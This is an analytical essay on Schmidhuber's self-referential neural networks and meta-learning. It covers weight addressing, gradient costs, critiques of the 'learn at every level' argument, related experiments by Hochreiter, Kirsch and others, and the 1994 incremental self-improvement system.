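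All this requires addressing to be clean, which it is only approximately. Suppose g = exp(−4d²), where d² is the squared distance between the addresses. For binary addresses, d² is simply the number of bits in which they differ. A connection whose address differs in one bit contributes exp(−4), or 1.8% of its weight, and one that differs in two bits contributes 0.03%. Every address has ten possible neighbours at a distance of one bit and 45 at a distance of two. If all 1,024 addresses were in use and all weights equal, the unwanted part of a reading would be

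(1 + exp(−4))¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 0.20

or about 20% of the wanted part. With only 648 connections it is somewhat less. The error can be much worse when the weights differ: with a target weight of 0.1 and neighbours of 1, the reading could come to almost 0.3. Positive and negative neighbours would partly cancel.

Writing causes the same cross-talk, and the unintended changes accumulate. One change of 0.3 moves each neighbouring weight by about 0.0055, which hardly matters, but a hundred such changes at the same address would move each by about 0.55.

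The calculation also assumes that the analysing units take values of exactly 0 or 1. If each is off by 0.1, the target connection contributes only 67% of its weight, and if all the weights are equal, the other connections together can contribute almost half as much as the target.

### Training the initial weights

The network's weights are random at first, so its changes to itself are random too. A hand-written procedure has to find weights that make good use of the ability to read and write. In the Amsterdam paper, Schmidhuber does this with gradient descent on the initial weights, those the network has at the start of a training sequence. The network can change its weights while the sequence runs, and when the sequence ends, the procedure goes back to the initial weights and adjusts them.

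The quantity to minimise is half the squared error, summed over all outputs and all time steps:

E_total = ½ Σ_t Σ_k eval_k(t+1)²

One sequence may contain several tasks, for example the rows of the truth table for AND followed by those for OR. Errors made before the network has learned a task count as much as later ones, so a network that learns the second task faster has a lower total error. The objective therefore favours better learning, although it measures only ordinary errors.

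Take one initial weight and call it v. The procedure needs to know how E_total would change if v changed slightly. In an ordinary recurrent network it is enough to follow the effect of v on the units' activities. Here v can also affect which weights the network later changes and by how much, so the procedure has to follow two sets of derivatives:

p_u(t) = ∂u(t)/∂v, the effect of v on the activity of unit u

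q_ij(t) = ∂w_ij(t)/∂v, the effect of v on a weight later in the sequence

At the first step every p is 0, because no activity depends on v yet. Every q is 0 as well, except that q is 1 for the connection to which v belongs. The chain rule then gives each step from the one before. For a non-input unit k,

p_k(t+1) = f′ · Σ_l [ w_kl(t) · p_l(t) + y_l(t) · q_kl(t) ]

where f′ is the slope of the activation function. The first product in the brackets is the usual one: v changed the activity of unit l, and that activity reaches k through the weight. The second is there because v may have changed the weight itself.

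For a written weight, let h_ij stand for the value of g at that connection, given the current modifying units. Then

q_ij(t+1) = q_ij(t) + p_Δ(t) · h_ij + Δ(t) · ∂h_ij/∂v

So v can affect a weight because it had already affected it, because it changes the amount written, or because it changes where the network writes. The last term requires a sum over the address bits:

∂h_ij/∂v = 2g′ · Σ_m [ mod_m(t) − adr_m(w_ij) ] · p_mod_m(t)

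Here g′ is the derivative of g, and m runs over the ten bits. The derivative of val is similarly the sum of g · q_ij + w_ij · ∂g/∂v over all connections, with the analysing units in place of the modifying ones. The derivative of the eval unit is −p_o(t) if there was a target and 0 otherwise, and the derivative of the normal input is 0, because the design assumes that the network's outputs do not affect its later inputs and targets.

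With these quantities the gradient is

∂E_total/∂v = − Σ_t Σ_k eval_k(t+1) · p_o_k(t)

and after the sequence v ← v − η · ∂E_total/∂v, with a fixed learning rate η. The procedure does this for all 648 initial weights.

As a made-up example, let v be the weight from eval to delta, initially 0.5. The normal input is always 1, and its weight to the output is 0.4. The target is 1 and is given only at steps 4 and 8. The output and delta units pass on their sums unchanged, and other connections have no effect.

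- At step 4 the output is 0.4, so eval receives 0.6 at step 5.
- At step 6 the delta unit has an activity of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and p_Δ is 0.6, because that activity rises by 0.6 for each unit increase in v.
- The modifying units hold the address of the connection from input to output. At step 7 its weight is 0.7, and q for this connection is 0.6.
- At step 8 the output is 0.7, p_o is 0.6 and the error is 0.3.

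The gradient is therefore −0.3 × 0.6 = −0.18. With η = 1, gradient descent raises v from 0.5 to 0.68, and on the next run the network corrects more of its error. After enough repetitions, v approaches 1, the value at which one change removes the whole error.

In this example v is the learning rate of the network's own error-correcting rule, so the outer procedure has improved a learning algorithm. The connection from eval to delta also has an address, so the network could change v halfway through a sequence. Schmidhuber infers from such possibilities that the network embeds a chain of "meta-networks", but the derivation alone does not establish this. The example also assumes that the modifying units already hold the right address, and finding it is probably the harder part.

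### The cost of the derivatives

The procedure must store one q for every pair of a current weight and an initial weight. For the small network, that is 648² = 419,904 values, compared with about 17,000 values of p. Storage grows with the square of the number of connections and does not depend on the length of the sequence.

Updating each q requires a sum over about log n address bits, so the time per step is of order n² log n, or roughly 4.2 million multiplications for the writing part alone. The 1991 procedure required a similar amount of computation, on the order of the number of weights in F times the number of weights in S. Combining the two networks into one makes that product n².

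The three papers differ on this figure. The San Francisco paper gives n² log n in both its introduction and its derivation. The Amsterdam paper gives n log n in its abstract and introduction, and the Brighton paper, *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight Change Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 1993), gives n log n in its introduction, but the derivations in both papers end with n² log n. The larger figure has to be right, because no procedure can update n² numbers in n log n operations. The smaller figure is for running the network for one step without training it, which takes thousands of operations here instead of millions.

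The self-referential procedure takes only a logarithmic factor more time than real-time recurrent learning, then the standard fixed-storage method for ordinary recurrent networks. Real-time recurrent learning takes on the order of N⁴ operations per step for N non-input units, according to *A Fixed Size Storage O(n3) Time Complexity Learning Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 1992), which describes a way to get the same gradient in N³. A fully connected network has about N² connections, so the self-referential procedure needs about N⁴ log N operations. It also needs about N times as much storage, because the standard method has no q.

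However, the standard method already needed a lot of memory and computation. With 100 hidden units, the self-referential network has 17,820 connections and about 318 million values of q. At four bytes each, these values take up 1.3 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary workstation had in 1993. The writing part would take nearly five billion multiplications per step. Schmidhuber mentions that known speed-ups could help, but he did not pursue them in these papers. He wanted to show that such an algorithm was possible.

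### Fixed sequences and discarded weights

Schmidhuber mainly criticizes his own procedure for depending on fixed training sequences. A person decides where each sequence begins and ends, and the San Francisco paper says that the weights the network has given itself are "essentially thrown away" at the end. In the example with v, the network raises one weight from 0.4 to 0.7, but the next sequence starts from 0.4 again, apart from any change made by gradient descent. The network can improve within a sequence, but only the hand-written procedure carries anything over to the next.

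He suggests a simple fix. After each sequence, the system compares the final weights with the best weights so far and keeps them if they are better. The network could then change its own initial weights, and he argues that performance could never get worse. This holds only if the comparison is reliable. A set of weights may do better on one sequence by luck and worse on the next, and the more comparisons the system makes, the more of these lucky sets it will accept.

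He would have preferred a system that learns by itself to divide a continuous stream of input into useful sequences, without training sequences, but he left that to future research.

All three papers are theoretical and report no experiments. Running the network would first require choosing the activation functions, the learning rate, the numbering of the connections and g. According to the San Francisco paper, the system "must still learn to use this mechanism", and only experiments could show how practical the approach is. Irie and colleagues, who redesigned the network in 2022, found "few if any practical studies" of such networks in the decades between.

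The papers also mention two alternatives. The technical report of November 1992 describes a version that learns from rewards. Schmidhuber calls its learning algorithm more general and less complex, but also less informed, presumably because a reward does not show in which direction each weight should move. The other alternative is a variant that needs less computation and, he writes, has fewer problems with local minima. The report on this variant was then still in preparation, and the papers give no figures to support the comparison. The variant seems to be the method published in *Reducing the ratio between learning complexity and number of time-varying variables* (Schmidhuber, 1993). By his later account, that method changes weights through products of two activities, like the more compact interface of 1991, so it needs no binary addresses.

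### A narrow g and the missing gradient

A local minimum is a set of weights that no small change improves, although much better weights exist elsewhere. Schmidhuber expected many of them because the network's activity is complex. The addressing scheme seems to create a more specific difficulty. He recommends a narrow peak for g to keep cross-talk low, but he also requires g to be differentiable so that gradient descent can train the addresses. These two aims are in tension, which he does not discuss in the papers.

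Suppose the modifying units are logistic and the initial weights are small, so that all ten units start near one half. The squared distance to every address is then about 10 × ¼ = 2.5, and with g = exp(−4d²), g is about exp(−10), or 0.000045, for every connection. The network therefore hardly changes any weight, whatever the delta unit does. The slope of g is almost as small, so the gradient contains very little information about which weights it would be useful to change.

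The next table repeats the calculation for several widths. The second column gives the most that cross-talk can add, as a multiple of the wanted part, to a reading at an exact address when all weights are equal. The last two columns give g and its slope for one address unit when all ten units are at one half.

| g | Cross-talk | g at the start | Slope at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−d²) | 22 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
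| exp(−2d²) | 2.6 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| exp(−4d²) | 0.20 | 0.000045 | 0.00018 |
| exp(−8d²) | 0.003 | 0.000000002 | 0.00000002 |

The widest function has a usable slope, but its readings are mostly noise from other weights. Readings are nearly perfect with the narrowest function, but its slope is practically zero. No row has both accurate readings and a usable slope, and longer addresses make the conflict worse.

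Larger initial weights would push the modifying units towards 0 or 1, so the network would select an address from the start, but they would not help it find a better one. At an exact address, the slope for the selected connection is zero because g peaks there. The ten neighbouring addresses each contribute a slope of about 0.15. But two random ten-bit addresses differ in five bits on average, and at that distance g is about 0.000000002, so the gradient barely reflects a useful weight that far away.

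Training might still succeed. The gradient is tiny but exact, and the network might find a route through neighbouring addresses, each slightly more useful than the last. That would depend heavily on how the connections are numbered, which the papers leave open. If the numbers are arbitrary, connections with neighbouring addresses have nothing in common. An address could instead use five bits for the unit where a connection starts and five for the unit where it ends, which is enough for 27 starting points and 24 end points. Changing one bit would then lead to a connection that shares one end with the old one. Training could also begin with a wide g and narrow it gradually. Without such help, gradient descent seems likely to leave the self-modifying parts almost unused and train the rest as an ordinary recurrent network.

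A later toy program, cybertronai's *self-referential-weight-matrix*, avoids the problem by replacing binary addresses with two soft pointers, one over the six rows and one over the six columns of a small weight matrix. The entries of each pointer add up to 1, so if both pointers start uniform, each of the 36 weights gets 1/36 of a change, or about 0.028. This is several hundred times the 0.000045 above. The program learned to distinguish four Boolean functions, given four examples of each, with 99.6% of answers correct in the main run and 95.0% in the worst of eight runs.

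This is weak evidence about the 1993 network. The program can rewrite only those 36 weights, while another 169 parameters, including the ones that control the writing, change only through outside training. In that respect it is closer to the two networks of 1991. It also has six recurrent hidden units that could remember the examples without any weight changes, and cybertronai reports no run with the writing switched off. The page describes the 1993 work as including a small experiment, but none of the three papers contains one. A version with a single matrix that rewrites all of itself is on cybertronai's list of things to try, and cybertronai expects it to be "much harder to optimize".

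## Does access to all its weights let a network learn at every level?

Schmidhuber did not run the 1993 network, so the claim that it can learn at every level rests on an argument. Schmidhuber gives it in nearly the same words in all three papers:

1. A recurrent network with enough units and enough time can compute any function that a given finite computer can compute.
2. This network receives its own errors as inputs, and it can read and write every one of its weights.
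3. It can therefore run any computable procedure that turns weights and errors into weight changes.
4. The weights that carry out this procedure are among those it can change, so it can also change how it changes itself, and how it changes that.
5. The network therefore contains a chain of meta-networks.

He qualifies most of these claims with "in principle" and makes an exception for the time and storage limits of any finite network. Irie and colleagues still use the same qualifier in 2022. The claims about computing power mostly hold, with a caveat about storage. The problem is inferring that a network learns at every level because it can change every level.

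### Computing any function

A conventional computer repeatedly applies Boolean functions, and a recurrent network can imitate this with units that act as logic gates. In the San Francisco paper, Schmidhuber says the imitation is limited by storage (the hidden units) and time (the number of steps for which each input stays constant).

Schmidhuber's claim depends on the network having enough hidden units. In the small network of 24 non-input units, leaving the hidden units aside, the next step depends on 25 activities and has to produce 22. Even if each activity were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of 738,197,504 possible functions from 25 bits to 22 bits. The 648 weights, at 32 bits each, have only 2 to the power of 20,736 settings, so this network can compute almost none of those functions. Schmidhuber's claim covers only the far smaller set that a given computer can finish in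 a fixed number of cycles, and he would add hidden units until the network could compute them.

Adding units does not fully solve the problem when the data are the network's own weights. Ordinary gradient descent computes all the weight changes from the same old weights, then applies them together. The 1993 network changes one weight at a time, so to get the same result it has to store up to 648 pending changes, and it has only 24 units to store them in. A bigger network has even fewer units per weight, because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of units. The network could store pending changes in some of its weights, but then it could run the procedure only on the rest. So "any computable weight-change algorithm" seems too strong, although "a very large variety of them" would be fair.

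The proof also assumes that the weights stay constant while the network imitates the computer. The unit that computes AND, for example, has weights of 1 and 1 and a constant of −1.5. If the network adds 0.6 to the first weight, the unit outputs 1 whenever x₁ is 1, and whatever relied on it stops working. A network that replaces one learning procedure with another has to keep functioning through every intermediate version. Programmers avoid this problem by writing the new program in spare memory and switching over at the end. A network with spare units could do the same, but it would have to learn how.

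### From access to learning

Access to all its weights lets a network change at every level, but it learns only if those changes are improvements. A network with random weights may, within its first few steps, change the weights that govern its weight changes. This is not meta-learning, because the changes are as likely to do harm as good.

An ordinary computer that keeps its program in writable memory also meets the argument's conditions, provided someone feeds it its errors. It can read and overwrite every instruction, including those that do the overwriting, but if its memory holds random bits it will learn nothing. Unlike the computer, the 1993 network has a gradient, which is supposed to lead from random weights to useful ones. The argument for learning at every level therefore depends on how well that gradient works, and with a narrow addressing function it provides very little information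 about which weights the network should change.

Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, a doctoral thesis that Schmidhuber supervised, describes learning as a rise in reward over time, and meta-learning as an increase in the speed of that rise. A network that needs 40 examples for each new Boolean function, however many it has met before, is learning but not learning to learn. If it needs 40 examples for the first function, then 36, 32 and 28 for the next three, its learning is getting faster. If it needs 40, 38, 33 and 24, the savings are also growing, as one would expect if the network were improving the way it improves. Tasks that happen to get easier would produce the same numbers, so a proper test has to shuffle the order of the tasks.

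The training objective doesn't measure the level at which a network learns, so a higher level matters only through its effect on the summed errors. If the network changes how it learns during one task, the change can reduce errors in the next. If it changes how it makes those changes, it must then change how it learns again before there is any benefit, and it needs a further task for that benefit to appear. Each extra level therefore needs a longer sequence and a gradient that carries credit across more of it. Where a simpler solution lowers the errors as much, the objective doesn't favor adding levels. I would guess that one or two levels are useful on sequences of a few tasks, but only an experiment could settle that.

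Schmidhuber concedes that the objective has to stay fixed. The network also cannot alter the gradient procedure that adjusts its initial weights, that procedure's learning rate, the addresses, or the function g. A fixed objective is hard to object to, because without one no change would count as an improvement. The addressing rule is more like hardware, and mainly makes some changes slow or noisy. The fixed gradient procedure is the most serious limit, because it determines which of the representable learning algorithms the system reaches.

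### Where the definition gets difficult

Several systems come close to being self-referential, and some are hard to classify.

| System | What changes the learning | What changes that | Self-referential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm that tunes a network's learning rate | Mutation and crossover | Nothing | No |
| Genetic algorithm whose candidates carry their own mutation rates | The inherited mutation rate | A preset rate | No, unless the rate also applies to itself |
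| One network that sets another's weights | The first network | Gradient descent | No |
| Recurrent network with weights frozen after training | Its activations | Its activations | Depends on whether frozen weights count as adjustable |
| The 1993 network | Its weights and activations | The same weights and activations | Yes, during a sequence |

If the fast network of 1991 could set the slow network's weights in return, the two together would meet the definition, even though neither would alone. Whether the definition is met therefore depends on what counts as the system.

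Evolved mutation rates are harder to judge. Suppose every candidate carries a number that sets how strongly its offspring mutate, and this number mutates too. *Higher Order and Self-Referential Evolution for Population-Based Methods* points out that someone still has to choose in advance how fast the mutation rates mutate. One can put that choice into the candidate as another number, but then someone has to choose how fast that number mutates, and so on.

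Lu, Towers and Foerster (2023), in *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution*, study a stripped-down version in which one can see the levels. A candidate is a list of numbers x⁰, x¹, …, xⁿ, and its fitness is simply x⁰. In each generation every number changes by

xⁱ ← xⁱ + xⁱ⁺¹ + noise

except the last, which changes by noise alone. So x¹ is the speed at which fitness improves, x² is the speed at which that speed improves, and so on. To make the list self-referential, they add the last number to itself.

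Whether evolution favours the higher numbers depends on how many candidates survive. Without noise, a candidate that starts at (0, 1, 0) has a fitness of 1 after one generation, 3 after three and 5 after five. One that starts at (0, 0, 1) has a fitness of 0, 3 and 10 at the same points. If only the best candidate survives the first generation, the second lineage dies out before its advantage appears, but if two survive, it may last long enough to overtake the first. Lu and colleagues prove that, in general, keeping only the best candidate exerts no selection on x² or anything above it, while keeping several does.

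In their simulations, with 2,048 candidates of which two survived, fitness grew roughly as the nth power of time with n such meta-parameters, and exponentially in the self-referential version. More levels did not always help when the target moved and candidates had to predict the next value of a function. Going from one level to three cut the average error from 7.5 to 0.56 for t², but raised it from 0.00037 to 0.05 for the line t.

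The result comes from a toy model in which the levels are labelled and simply add up. Still, it suggests a problem with Schmidhuber's 1993 suggestion to keep a network's final weights only if they beat the best so far. That rule also keeps only one network, and it would discard a network that performs slightly worse now but improves faster.

### The recurrent network with frozen weights

The frozen-weight case poses the most difficulty for the 1993 argument because it has been tested experimentally. Hochreiter and colleagues trained recurrent networks on long sequences of examples from many functions. At each step the network received the arguments of the current example and the correct answer to the previous one. It did not receive the current answer because it might have simply copied that to the output. A fixed gradient procedure adjusted the weights during training. The weights were then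 frozen, so the network could hold what it learned about a new function only in its activations.

The main comparison used the 14 Boolean functions of two inputs that a single unit can compute.

| Network | Training passes | Test error per step | Successful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elman network, 15 hidden units | 5,000 | not given | No |
| Recurrent, 20 units, gradient cut off after two steps | 40,000 | not given | No |
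| Recurrent, 10 units, real-time recurrent learning | 20,000 | 0.21 | No |
| LSTM, 6 hidden units and 6 memory cells | 1,000 | 0.038 | Yes |

The network trained with real-time recurrent learning had learned almost nothing, since answering 0.5 every time would give an error of 0.25. This casts doubt on the 1993 design, whose training procedure extends the same method to a harder problem. LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with memory cells that hold a value until the network replaces it, later learned all 16 Boolean functions, needing about six examples for each new one.

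Those six examples are less impressive than they look, because the network was trained on 256 sequences, which probably included all 16 functions. Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, examined the memory cells and found that the network had given each of the 16 functions a four-bit code. It was identifying which familiar function it had been given. They note that this method works only for small sets of functions.

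The quadratic functions of two variables are a better test. The experimenters drew each function's six coefficients at random from a continuous range, so the test functions were new. A larger LSTM with 5,373 weights learned to approximate such a function after about 35 examples. Younger and colleagues also found a signal inside the network that shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples seen. They believe the network used this signal to give early errors more influence. If so, the network had developed something like a learning rate that starts high and falls, and it adjusted this rate without changing any weights.

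The length of the training sequences also changed the resulting learning algorithm. On a set of functions with three parameters, sequences of 64 examples produced a learner that needed about 10 examples to learn a function, after which its maximum error was 0.07. With 1,000 examples per function, early mistakes contributed less to the total error, and the resulting learner took about 50 examples but reduced the maximum error to 0.05.

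The system does not meet the strict definition while gradient descent is still adjusting its weights, because the network cannot change them itself. Once the weights are frozen, only the activations still vary, and the network controls those. Kirsch calls such networks "partially self-referential", which seems about right.

### Does rewriting weights add anything?

Younger and colleagues describe how to convert a network in which a weight changes into one whose weights are all constant. A small recurrent network can reproduce the rule that updates the weight and keep the weight's current value circulating in a loop. A unit that multiplies the input by this value then replaces the original connection, so the old weight becomes an activation.

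Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) claim in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* that for every self-referential network with given starting values, some network with fixed weights and a large enough memory produces the same outputs for every input sequence. The fixed-weight network stores the other network's weights in its memory, looks them up at each step, computes the changes and stores the results. The converse also holds, because a network with fixed weights is a self-referential network that never changes some of its variables. So if a hand-written procedure trains the starting values anyway, self-reference does not extend what the system can represent.

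Schmidhuber's 1993 premises already suggested that a network can run a learning algorithm without rewriting its weights. He claimed that a network with constant weights is computationally universal, and such a network, if it receives its errors as input, can run a learning algorithm on values held in its activations. The rewritten weights also last no longer than activations do, since the 1993 procedure discards them at the end of a sequence, which is when Hochreiter and colleagues reset their activations.

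Rewriting weights does give a network more room to store numbers, which had already been the attraction of fast weights. Storing as many in activations takes a much larger network. Rewriting might also make training easier. Younger and colleagues attribute the success of LSTM partly to memory loops that preserve a value exactly, and a weight in the 1993 network similarly keeps its value until the network adds something to it. An ordinary recurrent network with writable weights might therefore learn tasks that the ordinary networks in the table failed to learn. Kirsch and Schmidhuber allow that the two types of network may differ in how easily they train, but their equivalence result doesn't cover such differences.

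### Leaving out the outer optimiser

Kirsch and Schmidhuber make a stronger case for self-reference by removing the hand-written training procedure. If nothing outside the network adjusts its weights, any weight the network cannot change keeps its random starting value. In 2022 they called memory-based networks "inadequate" for this setting, although they allowed in a footnote that random fixed weights might be good enough. Kirsch takes a milder position in his thesis, where he writes that a network with fixed weights would also work if someone could set them so that its memory could express any learning algorithm, but he left building such a network for future work.

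A network that updates all its variables also has to reuse some of them. Suppose it has three variables, a, b and c. If each new value depends only on that variable's own old value, the variables never affect one another. But if the new a depends on both a and b, only c is left for the new b and the new c, so at least one old value must be used twice. In a real network the reuse is massive, and as with the more compact interface of 1991, the network cannot change all its weights independently in a single step.

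Their network adapts a design by Irie and colleagues. Each layer has one matrix W, which turns the input x into an output y, two lists of numbers called the key k and the query q, and four learning rates β:

y, k, q, β = Wψ(x)

W ← W + σ(β) · [ψ(Wψ(q)) − ψ(Wψ(k))] ⊗ ψ(k)

Here ψ squashes values to between −1 and 1, σ to between 0 and 1, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. The update moves what the matrix returns for the key towards what it returns for the query. For a layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs, W has 3,200 entries, and apart from the learning rates, all their changes are determined by two lists with 132 numbers in total. One of the four learning rates applies to the part of W that produces the learning rates, so the network also controls how fast that part changes.

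The procedure around the network is called Fitness Monotonic Execution. It starts with one random network and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a stored network, with better average reward giving a better chance.
2. Run it for 1,000 steps in the environment while it rewrites itself.
3. Store the result as a new network.

Variety comes from randomness in the network's actions and in the environment. No step computes a gradient or adds noise to the weights, and adding noise to the inputs did not help. The store has 100 buckets covering the current range of performance, each holding the 100 most recent networks at its level. Buckets with better-performing networks get exponentially more turns. The scheme also allows every turn to go to the single best network, but the proof by Lu and colleagues suggests that this would be a mistake.

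Kirsch and Schmidhuber compared the self-modifying network with hill climbing on three tasks. Hill climbing used the same selection method but replaced the network's own changes with random noise of a tuned size.

- In a two-armed bandit, one choice always pays 1 and the other 0. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, the system had a network that always chose the better arm. Hill climbing did equally well.
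- In Cartpole, the network has to balance a pole on a moving cart. Over 1,000 rounds and five random seeds, the self-modifying network improved faster than hill climbing and ended up balancing the pole for about 100 steps.
- In a second bandit, the good arm switched at random intervals. Networks that received the reward as an input changed their choice after a switch, and networks without it did not.

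The simple bandit shows only that self-modification is no worse than noise on a very easy problem. If every round was a full run, finding out which of two arms gives a reward took about 40,000 pulls. The switching bandit does show learning, because behaviour changes in response to reward without any outside weight update. But a network with frozen weights and a little memory could do the same, so the question mark in Kirsch's thesis caption for it, "Learning to learn (to learn?)", is appropriate.

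The claim about learning at higher levels rests on the cartpole results. Kirsch and Schmidhuber take the faster progress as a sign that selection favoured better ways of self-modifying as well as better balancing. That is possible, but the updates might also have been better than random noise from the first round and never improved, because they have a structure that noise lacks and depend on what the network has just experienced. One could check by matching early and late networks for balancing skill and measuring how much each improves over its next few runs. The paper does not report such a test, and Lu and colleagues remark that this work does not prove that higher-order meta-learning took place.

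A person still set the selection rule, the layout of the layers, the length of a run and the reward, and the network cannot change any of them. Kirsch rejected a standard evolutionary algorithm for the top level because the system could never alter it. The same is true of Fitness Monotonic Execution, though it prescribes less, since it determines which networks run but not how they change. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether to call it a minimal meta-optimiser. In the thesis, Kirsch adds that the system settles on a fixed solution instead of improving indefinitely, as he would expect in such simple environments. Once a network always picks the rewarded arm, a better way of improving cannot increase its reward.

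## Keeping only the self-changes that speed up reward: the 1994 system

In 1994 Schmidhuber replaced the 1993 network, which depended on fixed training sequences, with a system that has one uninterrupted life. Nothing resets its memory, and its only goal is to collect as much reward as possible before that life ends, at a time it may not know in advance. He called this approach incremental self-improvement.

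The system grew out of his experiments with universal search. In September 1994 he tried raising the probabilities of instructions that had appeared in successful programs, so that later searches would find similar programs sooner. By his own account, some of the results looked more impressive at first glance than those of the final system, but he had chosen the adjustments by rule of thumb and saw no principle behind them. In the final system, the programs themselves change the probabilities, and a fixed test determines which changes stay, based on the reward that follows them. He meant this test to supply the credit assignment that his 1987 designs had lacked.

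### Programs drawn from probabilities

The system's memory is a row of about 1,100 numbered cells. Most are work cells, which hold numbers, including inputs from the environment. Fewer than a hundred are program cells. Each program cell has a probability for every value it can take, and in the first experiment there were 19 values, one for each instruction, all with a starting probability of 1/19. A pointer marks the current program cell, and the system repeats the same cycle throughout its life:

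1. It draws a value from the current cell's probabilities and treats it as an instruction.
2. It draws the instruction's arguments, up to three, from the cells that follow.
3. It executes the instruction and moves the pointer past the arguments, or to wherever a jump instruction sends it.
4. If the instruction is invalid, the pointer returns to the first program cell.

A program is a stretch of the instructions this process generates, so the first programs are random. The instructions include arithmetic, copying and conditional jumps, which together can express any computation that fits in the memory. An argument can take only nineteen values, too few to address 1,100 cells directly, so it usually points to a work cell that holds the address.

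Three instructions deal with the probabilities themselves. GetP copies a probability into a work cell, where other instructions can use it. IncP raises the probability of one value in one program cell, and DecP lowers it. IncP also takes a number c between 1 and 99, and for the chosen value j and every other value k it computes

P_j ← 1 − (c/100)·(1 − P_j)

P_k ← (c/100)·P_k

From a starting probability of 1/19, or about 5%, c = 50 raises the chosen value to 53% and c = 2 raises it to 98%, so a single instruction can make a random cell almost predictable. IncP and DecP have no effect if they would push any probability below 0.001, so every instruction remains possible. This limit also prevents any program from becoming fully reliable. With 19 values, no probability can exceed 0.982, so an instruction with three arguments comes out as intended at most 93% of the time.

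IncP and DecP have probabilities in the program cells like any other instruction, so they can change where and how often they themselves occur. This makes the system self-referential without a separate meta-level. The first IncP or DecP begins a self-modification program, which can also contain any other instructions. The program ends when the system executes the instruction EndSelfMod, and the next IncP or DecP begins another.

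### The rule that undoes changes

Before IncP or DecP changes a cell, the system saves the cell's old probabilities on a stack, together with the time and the total reward so far. After every instruction, unless a self-modification program is still running, a procedure that the system cannot modify checks the stack. If R(t) is the total reward at time t, the reward rate since a program that began at time t₁ is

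(R(t) − R(t₁)) / (t − t₁)

The most recent program on the stack must have a higher reward rate than the one before it or, if it is the only one left, a higher rate than the system has had over its whole life. If the program fails this test, the procedure restores the old probabilities and checks the next program. It has to keep checking because restoring probabilities takes time, which counts against the programs that remain.

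Suppose change A starts at time 1,000, when the total reward is 100, and change B starts at time 2,000, when the total is 250. The table gives the rates at two later times.

| Reward rate | Time 3,000, total reward 450 | Time 4,000, total reward 520 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole life | 450 / 3,000 = 0.15 | 520 / 4,000 = 0.13 |
| Since A | 350 / 2,000 = 0.175 | 420 / 3,000 = 0.14 |
| Since B | 200 / 1,000 = 0.20 | 270 / 2,000 = 0.135 |

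At time 3,000 the procedure keeps both changes. By time 4,000 reward has slowed, and the reward rate since B has fallen below the rate since A, so the procedure undoes B. It keeps A because the rate since A is still above the rate over the learner's whole life.

The reward rate since B is higher than the rate since A exactly when reward has come faster after B than it did between A and B. Here it came at 0.135 after B and 0.15 between A and B, so B fails the test. A passes because the rate before it was only 0.10. The rule thus compares the reward rate over all the time since a change with the rate in the period just before it. If A made good self-modifications more likely and B was one of them, the reward that followed B also counts for A. The rule can therefore credit a change that improved later learning, even if that change never earned any reward directly.

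If a self-modification program begins and reaches EndSelfMod between two rewards, its rate at the first check is zero, and the procedure undoes its changes immediately. The changes can last only if the program keeps running until a reward arrives. Schmidhuber wanted the system to learn how long to wait, and also wanted to protect pairs of changes that help only in combination. Waiting time counts in the rate, so a longer wait for the same reward lowers it.

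At the start, this requirement eliminates most programs, good or bad. EndSelfMod is one of 19 equally likely instructions, so a self-modification program lasts about 19 instructions on average. Each instruction takes about three time steps, one for each value the system draws, so the whole program takes about 60. In the first experiment a reward arrived every 1,000 steps, so only about 6% of the early programs would have still been running when one arrived.

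### Thirty variables and a maze

In the first experiment, the environment consisted of 30 variables, numbered 0 to 29. Every 1,000 time steps, the system received a reward equal to the number of variables that contained their own number, and then all the variables went back to zero. Variable 0 was therefore always right unless the system wrote something else into it. To get the others right, the system had to discover that the Write instruction changed the variables and that writing a variable's own number into it increased the reward.

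The second experiment used a 9-by-6 maze with seven blocked fields. The agent received a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and then went back to the start. Schmidhuber took the maze from Richard Sutton's 1991 work. Sutton's learner received its exact position, but this system received only whether it was at the goal and which of the four neighbouring fields were blocked, so different places could look the same.

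Schmidhuber ran each task for a billion time steps, first with IncP and DecP switched off and then with them on. A billion steps of the variables task took about half a day on a Sun workstation.

| | Without self-modification | With self-modification |
|---|---|---|
| Variables: total reward | 1.41 million | 18.7 million |
| Variables: average reward per 1,000 steps, at the end | 1.4 | 23.7 |
| Maze: average steps from start to goal | 12,637 | 79.7 |
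| Maze: fewest steps from start to goal | 168 | 22 |

A system that wrote every variable correctly from the start would have earned 30 million, so the learning system reached 62% of the maximum over its whole run and 79% by the end. About a million of the 1.41 million earned in the other run came from variable 0. The shortest route through the maze takes 14 moves of at least one time step each, so the best trial, at 22 steps, was close to the limit, but the average of 79.7 was far above it.

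One of the maze figures must be wrong. Schmidhuber gives the total reward without self-modification as 0.79 × 10⁸. But a billion steps at 12,637 per trial make about 79,000 trials, which yield 7.9 million, or 0.79 × 10⁷, at a reward of 100 each. The exponent is probably a misprint, since he repeats elsewhere that trials took more than 12,000 steps. The total with self-modification, 957 million, fits the other figures. It implies an average of about 104 steps per trial over the whole life, which is plausible if trials took 79.7 steps at the end and longer before. Self-modification therefore increased the total reward by a factor of about 120, rather than the 12 calculated from the printed totals.

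Progress came in bursts in both tasks. By time step 109 million, the system had written 21 variables correctly on one occasion, and it did not beat this for almost 100 million steps. It then reached 23, 24, 25 and 26 within 18 million steps. In the maze, its best trial stayed at 83 steps for over five million time steps, then fell to 32 in six stages. Schmidhuber compared these bursts to scientific revolutions, in which one discovery makes a series of smaller ones possible.

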